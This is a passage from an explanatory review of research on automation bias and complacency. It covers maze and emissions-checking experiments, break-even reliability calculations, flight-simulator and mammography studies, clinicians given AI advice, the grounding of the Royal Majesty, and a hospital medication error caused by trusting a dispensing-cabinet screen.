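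Participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which were easier to solve by eye. Highlighting the AI system's proposed route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with it in the largest mazes, where tracing a route unaided was hardest. When the system described its route in words ("left, up, right"), participants did no better than with no explanation. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue wherever it had passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

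In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, as the cost rule predicts. With an aid that is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher one. The researchers usually paid participants 4 dollars for 20 minutes. At that rate, 0.2 cents pays for less than a second of a participant's time, and 10 cents pays for half a minute.

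Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people accept wrong advice as a strategic choice, not because of an unavoidable bias. Their results show that people adjust their checking in the right direction when the effort or benefits change, but not that they check the right amount. Someone who always checks half as much as they should would also check more when the reward goes up. The results also don't show that the choice is conscious, and the researchers write that people weigh effort and benefits "subconsciously". The blue route may also have worked differently, by making errors so obvious that participants hardly needed to check.

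*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, is often taken as further evidence that effort discourages checking. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

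Participants who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more of the AI system's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68 percent compared with 66 percent). Beck and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people less inclined to object without making them worse at the task overall. Whether this matters depends on which mistake does more harm. In a safety inspection, accepting an error may do far more harm than rejecting a correct figure.

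The experiment is weak evidence about checking because the extra effort was in correcting errors, not in finding them. Participants had to read the table to know whether it needed correcting, though some may have skimmed it to avoid finding errors they would then have to correct.

A bonus had no consistent effect in this experiment, which seems to contradict the maze study. But the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the most accurate 10 percent of participants, so the average participant could expect 7.5 pence for all ten tables. Many of the errors were also hard to catch, and more motivation does little for people who don't know what to look for. Participants spotted 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the rules for classifying emissions.

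Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of early experience. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, but this did not clearly affect how participants judged the remaining seven. A learner with a uniform prior would expect an error rate of one in five after three confirmed successes and four in five after three errors. Both rates are high enough to justify a check that takes little effort, so the result does not contradict the learning account. But it does not support the idea that a few early successes are enough to make people careless.

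### Who bears the loss

The reasoning so far assumes that the person who checks also bears the full loss from errors, but the housing clerk bears only a small part of it. Suppose the tenant and the office together lose £500 from an uncaught error, while the clerk loses the equivalent of £50 in embarrassment and time spent on complaints. At 98 percent reliability, a check that takes £5 worth of the clerk's time is worth £9 to the tenant and the office but only 90 pence to the clerk. A clerk who skips the check is therefore acting reasonably in their own interests, but is still complacent by any standard that counts the tenant's.

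Aerossurance reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, has suggested replacing "complacency" with two more specific ideas. Some people fail to perceive a risk, while others perceive it correctly and tolerate it. In the cost rule, the first kind of person has the wrong value for r, and the second may have the right value but a small L. Telling the clerk how often the summaries are wrong would help only with the first problem. If the clerk already knows, the office has to make errors matter more to the clerk or make checking easier. A daily quota of summaries discourages checking, because each letter the clerks read puts them behind.

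Participants in experiments usually lose even less than the clerk. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not report it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three other studies tested experts on realistic tasks and found only weak evidence of automation bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI system's advice properly. This is plausible, but experts are also better at recognising errors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of skill.

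The work of checking can also fall on other people. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author has to structure an argument only once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning separately. If a scientist saves an hour by publishing an AI-written analysis unchecked, and 100 readers each spend ten extra minutes deciding whether to believe it, the readers lose almost 17 hours. Skipping the check could make sense for the scientist but waste everyone else's time, even if the analysis turned out to be correct.

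Conflicting interests can also lead to too much checking. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may verify every reading of a very reliable aid, because the doctor would be blamed for a missed tumour but not for making other patients wait longer. An employer can also end up worse off with a more accurate aid if staff respond by putting in much less effort, as a later section describes for recruiters.

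## How much do users' decisions suffer when the aid is wrong?

When an aid is wrong, people who use it usually make far more errors than people doing the same task without one. They may still do better overall, because an aid that is usually right can prevent more errors than it causes. Researchers need a comparison group without an aid to measure either effect, but many experiments, including some recent ones with doctors, lack one.

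### Break-even reliability

Overall accuracy with an aid depends on how well users do when it is right, how well they do when it is wrong, and how often each happens:

overall accuracy = r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Here r is the aid's reliability. The aid breaks even when this total equals the accuracy of people working without it. Solving for r gives

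break-even reliability = (accuracy without the aid − accuracy when it is wrong) ÷ (accuracy when it is right − accuracy when it is wrong)

In a targeting experiment that Ericka Rovira and colleagues published in 2007, participants in a simulated command post chose which friendly unit should engage an enemy target. They chose correctly 89 percent of the time without an aid and 70 percent of the time when the aid gave wrong advice. If we assume that they chose correctly 97 percent of the time when the advice was right, the break-even reliability, at which participants do equally well with and without the aid, is 0.19 ÷ 0.27, or about 70 percent. Participants would average 86 percent with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time, which is worse than working alone, and 94 percent with one that was right 90 percent of the time.

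The break-even point depends heavily on how often participants are assumed to be right when the advice is correct. If they were right 95 percent of the time, the aid would break even at 76 percent, and if they were always right, at 63 percent.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon had reached a similar threshold in 2007 by a different method, combining the results of earlier experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable is worse than no aid. The close agreement with the targeting example is partly luck, because changing the assumption can change the result considerably.

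Their threshold is also less precise than it sounds. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more formally for the Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. An aid that is right half the time might therefore help or harm, depending on the task.

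Rein and colleagues examined whether Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other, was accurate enough to show on controllers' radar screens. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger, and the tool correctly gives no alert for them. The tool's reliability was above the whole confidence interval when the researchers counted a large set of these correct non-alerts, and below it when they counted none. Published thresholds are therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how the supplier calculated reliability.

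The formula treats accuracy under wrong advice as fixed, but people may check a very reliable aid less and so catch fewer of its errors. Even if participants in the targeting example followed every piece of wrong advice, the break-even reliability would rise only to 0.89 ÷ 0.97, or about 92 percent. Any aid more reliable than that would still raise average accuracy.

That conclusion holds only if all errors are equally harmful. An aid that prevents ten trivial errors and causes one fatal error improves accuracy, but few people would want it. The formula also assumes that the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder or easier for people than the rest. If researchers have tested an unaided group on the same cases, it is better to compare aided and unaided accuracy separately for the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the aid improves accuracy by G when it is right and reduces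 it by H when it is wrong, it breaks even when it is right in a fraction H ÷ (G + H) of cases.

### Experiments in flight simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's 1999 experiment compared students who had a fallible aid with students who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed results. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to mention six, and gave a wrong instruction about six.

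| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to mention | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (inferred from the totals) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events that it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed them all. Yet the aided group got five more events right overall.

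The aid improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and reduced it by about 52 points when it was wrong. It would have broken even at a reliability of about 80 percent, and its actual reliability was 88 percent. The break-even point is probably somewhat lower, because the scoring favoured the unaided group on the critical events. For the six events that the aid failed to mention, the researchers counted any response, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed, while on ordinary events only the right button counted.

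The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain their errors. The aid announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were right, but the students estimated both figures at about 82 percent.

The aided students also gained little from having two sources of information. Someone who did exactly what the aid said would have got 88 events right. The students averaged 88.7, although they knew their other instruments were always accurate. They corrected nearly half of the aid's errors but failed to respond properly to about five of the events that it got right. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85 and 96 percent reliability improved people's ability to detect a signal, but note a similar shortfall in other recent studies, where people with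 an aid fell well short of the best performance possible.

Professional pilots have made the same kinds of error. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, crews handled an engine emergency using either a paper checklist or an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75 percent of crews with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those with the paper one. The paper group's results show that the emergency was confusing enough to mislead a quarter of crews without any automation.

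In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, even though the other engine instruments contradicted the message. According to Aviation Today, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a single alert. The study had no group without automation, so it does not show how many pilots would have made a similar mistake without the false message.

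When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" signals that would accompany a real fire but had never appeared. An investigator who relied on these interviews would conclude that the pilots had verified the warning. This is a reason to distrust any study that measures checking only by asking people about it.

Unlike the 1998 study, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's 2001 study of icing included a comparison group without an aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the problem can make it worse. Twenty-seven pilots flew a simulator in three groups, one with no aid, one with a display showing where the ice was, and one with a display showing what to do.

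Pilots with accurate information handled the ice better than the unaided group, and pilots with inaccurate information handled it worse. Inaccurate information did the most harm when the display gave a command. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to work out the response, which gives them another chance to notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it should. Each group had only about nine pilots, so the size of the difference between the displays is uncertain, but the difference fits Onnasch and colleagues' finding that failures do more harm once a system begins to select actions.

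### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. It is difficult to compare the effects of wrong advice and no advice because users may expect one kind of failure more than the other. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, dealt with this by making both failures equally unexpected. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. For those with an aid, it worked perfectly for several trials, then failed for the first time by giving one group wrong advice and the other group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

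When the aid was right, its users were faster and more accurate than the control group and had a lower workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both made all three measures worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Missing advice mainly slowed participants down.

Wickens and colleagues treat the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency, and conclude that automation bias is the bigger problem. But their experiment compared the effects of the two failures, not how much people checked beforehand. Someone who had completely stopped checking diagnoses would follow a wrong one, so the larger effect could also be a sign of complacency. As the Berlin experiments showed, people can make a commission error in several ways, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

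Students in Skitka's study followed the aid's wrong instructions more often (65 percent) than they missed events it failed to mention (41 percent). In a 2019 experiment, however, people who monitored three automated displays overlooked the automation's misses far more often than its false alarms.

This is probably because missing advice is harmful mainly when the user has no other sign that a decision is needed. Someone diagnosing a known fault can see that the aid has offered no diagnosis, so they do the work themselves, which takes longer. Someone who relies on an alarm to detect faults has no such cue if the alarm fails. The ranking of the two failures in a diagnosis task therefore shouldn't guide the design of an alarm.

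### Mammograms without prompts

In breast screening, the absence of a computer prompt can affect a decision even though the reader can see the whole image. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 professional readers were given 60 sets of mammograms with a detection tool's prompts. Half of the patients had cancer. The researchers chose cases so that the tool missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places or nothing at all.

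The readers recalled so few patients with unmarked cancers that the researchers wondered whether anyone could see those cancers. The researchers then showed the same mammograms, without prompts, to 19 other readers of similar experience. The table shows how often each group made the right decision (recalling patients with cancer and not recalling the others).

| Cases | Right decisions with prompts | Right decisions without prompts |
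|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy patients with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy patients with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for cancers the tool did not mark, which readers recalled 46 percent of the time without the tool and 21 percent with it. Six experienced readers later examined all 30 cancers, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. With these excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers rose to 54 and 33 percent, and the difference was still statistically significant.

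The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they decided to test the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with prompts may therefore have been more reluctant to recall patients in general. They recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those whose cancers the tool had marked correctly. For correctly marked cancers, the difference was nine percentage points and not statistically significant. If reluctance explained all of that difference and reduced recall of unmarked cancers by the same amount, the missing marks would still account for about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers, which is a large effect.

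The readers with prompts also had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. All of them had used the tool in an earlier clinical trial. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, it had left one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked case was cancer was between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4. In the new set, the chance was 1 in 3. Nobody told the readers about the change, in case knowing about it altered their behaviour.

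Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Eight thought the new cases were at least as easy as the old ones, and five thought the prompts were more useful than before because fewer were distracting. But the tool was now missing about twice as large a share of the cancers as before. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of what happens when an aid becomes less reliable without its users' knowledge, and it probably exaggerates the harm from a tool whose performance is stable.

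Alberdi and colleagues recorded only the readers' decisions, so they could not tell how many readers searched unmarked images less thoroughly and how many dismissed something suspicious because it had no mark.

In their later paper on why decisions are sometimes worse with computer support, Alberdi and colleagues argued that readers can detect fewer cancers without becoming less vigilant. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of healthy people. If a tool leads readers to recall patients they would otherwise have sent home, they have to recall fewer of the others. They may do this, deliberately or not, by requiring stronger evidence of cancer before they recall someone whose mammogram the tool has not marked.

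For example, suppose a reader working alone recalls 50 women in every thousand. With the tool, the reader would recall another ten, four of whom have cancer. To stay at 50, the reader stops recalling the ten women they were least suspicious about, one of whom has cancer. The reader examines every image as carefully as before and finds three more cancers overall, but misses one they would have found alone. This reader would look dangerously complacent in an experiment where the tool had failed to mark most of the cancers.

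This argument also affects the choice of remedy. Requiring readers to record a provisional decision before seeing the prompts is meant to make them search the whole image, but it would do little about a reader who has searched properly but now demands stronger evidence. The argument is plausible and consistent with the higher accuracy on healthy patients in the 2004 experiment, though those results don't show how much of the fall in detection it explains.

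A tool can also help some readers and hinder others. The clinical trial in which the readers first used the tool gives better evidence of this, because 50 readers examined the same 180 cases both with and without prompts. Its investigators found no significant effect on average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data by the difficulty of each cancer and the skill of each reader. They measured skill as the share of cancers a reader recalled without the tool, minus the share of healthy patients the reader recalled.

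Among the 44 less skilled readers, the tool raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most skilled, it reduced detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The gain applied to 1,980 combinations of reader and cancer, or about 32 additional detections, and the loss to 90 combinations, or about 13 fewer detections. Averaging over all readers and cases would hide both effects.

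The evidence for the loss is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after analysing the data, and only six readers were in the group that did worse. They had been selected for doing well without the tool, so some had probably been lucky and would have done worse on another reading anyway. The researchers thought this probably had little influence, because skill was not significantly correlated with detection in the unaided readings. But the correlation only narrowly missed significance, so this is not very reassuring. The finding should be tested in a new trial with groups defined in advance.

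### Recent studies of professionals

Older detection tools only marked areas of an image, whereas newer AI systems often suggest a judgement. In a 2023 experiment described by Inside Precision Medicine, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied how such suggestions affect radiologists at every level of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of them wrong.

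When the aid's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent among the least experienced, 25 percent among the moderately experienced and 45 percent among the most experienced.

These falls of 35 to 60 points overstate the harm of wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. The radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, so the two effects can't be separated. In the targeting example, participants scored 27 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 19 points lower than when they worked alone.

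Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays, with and without advice from an AI model. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time alone and 76 percent with advice from a standard model. With advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, accuracy fell to 62 percent.

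The harm from the biased model was therefore about four times the benefit from the standard model. If one case in five received biased advice and the rest standard advice, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. This is close to the break-even point in Skitka's experiment, but the two measures differ because the standard model was sometimes wrong too.

Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with ChatGPT recommendations that they could consult or ignore. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

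Doctors given the altered recommendations averaged 73 percent across all six cases, compared with 85 percent for those whose recommendations contained no inserted errors. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, the difference on those cases was about 23 points. The comparison group had good advice instead of none, so this trial also cannot show how far the doctors fell below their unaided level. It does suggest that a general course on the weaknesses of AI is not enough to protect people from its errors, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course helped.

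Emely Rosbach and colleagues compared 28 pathology experts' estimates of tumour cells before and after the experts saw an AI system's estimate. The advice improved the estimates overall, but in about 7 percent of cases the experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice.

This effect is much smaller than the one Dratsch found, possibly in part because the pathologists had studied each image and given an answer before they saw the AI's advice. They could not rely on the AI instead of examining the image themselves. The 7 percent rate therefore measures how often people defer to bad advice after forming their own view, and leaves out errors by people who never form one.

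All four studies measured whether professionals' final answers were right or agreed with the advice. None recorded how thoroughly participants examined the evidence, so the studies show that wrong advice changes decisions but not that it reduces checking.

Two other recent experiments did record users' checking. One was Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers. In the other, published in 2025, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without an AI system. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. With the system, the radiologists looked directly at less of the breast (9.5 percent instead of 11.1 percent) and spent longer on the areas that contained tumours. They were also better at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue.

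The radiologists were therefore searching less of the image and making better decisions, as one would hope with an aid that is usually right. The harm would appear when the system fails to mark a cancer. To measure it, researchers would have to track radiologists' eye movements on a set of images with unmarked cancers, as Alberdi's group might have done in 2004, and compare them with the same radiologists' eye movements when reading without the aid.

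## Has complacency caused accidents and harm to patients?

People have contributed to accidents by checking automated aids too little, and at least one patient was harmed because a nurse believed a screen over a correct written record. Nobody knows how often this happens, because incident databases seldom record whether anyone checked the aid. Investigators can establish it in individual cases when they can tell from logs and testimony which checks the crew skipped. An aid that causes harm in this way may still prevent more harm than it causes.

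### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

At midday on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. At 10.25 the next evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began 52 minutes into the voyage, when the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose.

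Without satellite signals, the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates ignored wind and current. The autopilot treated them as satellite positions and steered by them, while a steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship off course. For more than 33 hours, the display showed the ship on its planned track.

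The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

The officers had good reason to expect an alarm, because when the GPS signal had been unreliable on earlier voyages, the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. On this voyage the map was steady. The NTSB thought that the officers had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of watching the receiver.

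They did plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master (the captain) required. This looked like a check on the GPS, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver itself, so the chart was bound to agree with the display.

The crew had several other ways to discover the error:

| Evidence of the error | How design or installation hid it | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
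| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS receiver, meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning | The letters were small, the warning chirp lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console | Copied positions from the receiver without noticing the letters |
| The position from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land | The autopilot could not compare it with the GPS position | Made no effective comparison |
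| Shallow water under the ship | No design fault identified | Left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting, instead of three metres |
| Buoys marking the traffic lanes to Boston | The radar map showed the ship on track | Misidentified one buoy and never saw the next |
| Red lights, then blue and white water ahead | The radar map showed the ship on track | Acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action |

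The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positioning systems at five and six o'clock on the last evening, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. If the drift was steady, the ship was by then about 14 miles west of its track. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C was faulty and concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems. The chief officer may have misread the figures, or remembered a check he had not made, much as pilots in a simulator remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

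Soon afterwards, he saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. He could not see it because of the glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at eight o'clock. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master he had. He later explained he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had the radar on its six-mile range, and the NTSB concluded that the 12-mile range would have shown him Nantucket. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding if it had been at its usual setting.

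### Design faults and lapses in monitoring

The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites. Its maker, Raytheon, assumed that other equipment would read this mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The receiver could also have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The NTSB thought that a systematic analysis of how the combined equipment could fail would probably have exposed these problems.

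None of this explains why the second officer ignored a missing buoy and the lookouts' reports. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line pointed out that a chart would have shown him there should be no shallow water where he thought the ship was. But he had been on the ship for less than six weeks, and his training on the system consisted of reading manuals and working alongside other officers. He probably had little experience of its failures.

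The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, faults in design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The loose cable, the missing alarm and the missing cross-check all seem to be "enabling" factors in Barnhart's sense. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the grounding, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to complacency.

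Whether the officers were complacent depends partly on the standard used to judge them. A guide posted on the bridge told them to identify navigation marks positively in coastal waters, and to call the master if they failed to sight one when expected. Both officers fell short of this. But the company's written rules only required them to check the ship's position at least every half-hour. The rules did not specify a method, so the officers were not required to compare GPS with Loran-C.

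The NTSB based its criticism of the missing comparison on the traditional practice of using two independent sources. It suggested that the officers may have thought this unnecessary after more than three years of reliable GPS. The cost rule for verification supports that practice. If a comparison takes $7 worth of an officer's time, it is worth making when it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $7 million loss. Three years of good service is little more than a thousand days, far too few to show that the chance was below one in a million.

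### How often investigators cite complacency

Accident reviews often mention complacency but seldom count the cases. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) suggested that an element of complacency "could have been a factor in many" accidents that the NTSB had attributed to pilot error. It defined complacency as being pleased with oneself, which is hard to detect in an accident report. The UK Civil Aviation Authority later reviewed incidents from 2002 and 2003 and interviewed trainers and inspectors. It found much evidence to support concern about crews' reliance on automation, but said that its database search needed further work.

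When researchers sort reports into categories, the results depend on which categories they use. In their review of NASA incident reports, Jones and Endsley counted distraction separately from over-reliance on automation. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) treated complacency as interchangeable with overconfidence in automation and divided it into four kinds, including "distraction complacency". To ask about this kind, Bhana's survey had pilots rate how often they deliberately checked the automation's mode after a late runway change. A pilot who forgot to check because of the runway change could therefore be classed as distracted under Jones and Endsley's categories but complacent under Bhana's.

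Endsley also classified the causes of 14 aviation accidents in which someone's awareness of the situation was a factor. Gawron's table of the results lists over-reliance only once, as over-reliance on "defaults", or assumptions about what normally happens. Endsley attributed another of the accidents, a crash on take-off with the flaps wrongly set, partly to workload and partly to an automatic system that failed to give the captain information. The NTSB said that in a similar crash, in Michigan in 1987, the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they would put two very similar accidents in different categories.

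The same accident can be attributed to both complacency and confusing displays. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountainside near Strasbourg. Gawron cites a magazine article that used the crash as an example of pilots becoming complacent because they trusted automation too much. According to the NTSB, French investigators found that the pilots had confused two nearly identical displays. They had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, a mistake pilots can make even while paying close attention.

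The word "complacency" is also used for accidents that have nothing to do with decision aids. Aerossurance lists a police helicopter crew who continued a night flight in worsening conditions, and an inquiry that criticised an organisation's complacent approach to safety after a soldier died parachuting. Counting every report that contains the word would therefore exaggerate the problem of complacency with decision aids, but it would also miss the *Royal Majesty* accident, where investigators wrote of "overreliance".

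A more careful count would still lack a comparison with ordinary journeys. Suppose investigators found that crews had failed to cross-check their instruments in 30 percent of accidents. That figure would have to be higher than the rate on ordinary journeys to suggest that cross-checking prevents accidents. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* testified that he did not normally use Loran-C to verify the GPS, so he had presumably skipped this check on earlier watches that ended safely, which would not have produced incident reports.

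### The dispute over folk models

Dekker and Hollnagel call complacency a folk model and think the problem lies in the concept itself, not just in how people code reports. An investigator who knows that a ship ran aground can call its officers complacent without finding out anything more about what they did. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers put less emphasis on uncertain states of mind and study the characteristics of people's performance instead.

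Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied to this and related criticism in 2008. They defended the scientific standing of three other concepts that critics had called folk models: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support these concepts and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. Because these measures are distinct from how well people perform, theories about the concepts can turn out to be false.

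The *Royal Majesty* investigation partly supports Dekker and Hollnagel. Its most useful findings are that the officers took their hourly positions from the GPS receiver, left the depth alarm at zero and did not confirm a buoy by sight. A cruise line could act on each of these specific findings without deciding whether its officers were complacent. It would have learned much less if the NTSB had reported only "overreliance".

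The case also shows how hindsight can distort the evidence. The misidentified buoy looks like an obvious clue to a reader who knows the ship's true position, but it appeared at the time, distance and bearing the chief officer expected, so it seemed to confirm that the ship was on course. The NTSB made some allowance for this. Fishing boats had radioed a cruise ship less than two hours before the grounding, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not answer, because the position they gave was far from where he believed he was and they expressed no urgency.

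But not every criticism of the crew depends on hindsight. The rule about missing buoys was on the bridge before the ship sailed, so the second officer was breaking it whether or not the ship ran aground. Claims about his checking can also be refuted. If a recording had shown him comparing the GPS with a faulty Loran-C receiver that agreed with it, the NTSB would have had to withdraw its criticism on that point. A claim that he was self-satisfied would be much harder to refute.

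Dekker and Hollnagel's warning about applying such concepts too broadly is particularly relevant to the second officer's false report. He may have lied because he was sure of the ship's position, or because he did not want to admit missing a buoy. Calling the lie complacency would hide this difference. The lie also misled the master, who was trying to check the ship's progress.

The reply by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens is a good defence of laboratory research, in which experimenters can measure trust or attention before an aid fails, but it is less useful for explaining a particular accident. The NTSB cited the 1993 flight simulation as evidence that people monitor automation poorly. That evidence makes the NTSB's account of the grounding more plausible, but nobody had measured these officers' trust in the GPS or recorded where they looked. Investigators could establish from logs, equipment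 and testimony that the officers missed several checks, but could only suggest why.

### A medication error and the limits of incident reports

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case analysed by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada. A patient should have received 300 mg of Dilantin, a drug that prevents seizures. The ward's medication record was correct, and a nurse had verified it against the prescriber's order, but the screen on the automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse who fetched the medicine noticed the discrepancy but accepted the screen as correct and gave the patient 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

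This nurse had compared the screen with independent information and seen that they disagreed, so the error looks more like automation bias than a failure to check. It resembles the rarest cause of commission errors in the Berlin experiments, which was discounting contrary evidence. Telling the nurse to look more carefully would not have helped, but a rule against giving a drug until someone had resolved the discrepancy might have prevented the error.

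The case is unusual because the report includes what the nurse noticed, presumably from the nurse's own account. A medical record would normally show only that the drug given matched the one on the screen. When a user accepts an aid's output, the record may not show whether they verified it, and nobody has a reason to ask until someone discovers an error and traces it to the aid.

Overriding a safeguard is easier to detect than unchecked acceptance because the user has to do something. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a study of medication errors that involved technology and an override. Analysts began with 790 reports from two years and excluded 207 for reasons such as the override being clinically justified or not having caused the error. They classified the other 583 based on their own interpretation of the written descriptions. A similar search for unchecked acceptance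 would have no obvious keyword.

The categories used for reports can also hide the problem. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 120 serious events related to health information technology. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the leading explanations were the interface between people and computers (33 percent), workflow and communication (24 percent) and clinical content (23 percent). An analyst could put the diltiazem error under any of these headings, so the absence of a large category for unchecked advice is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

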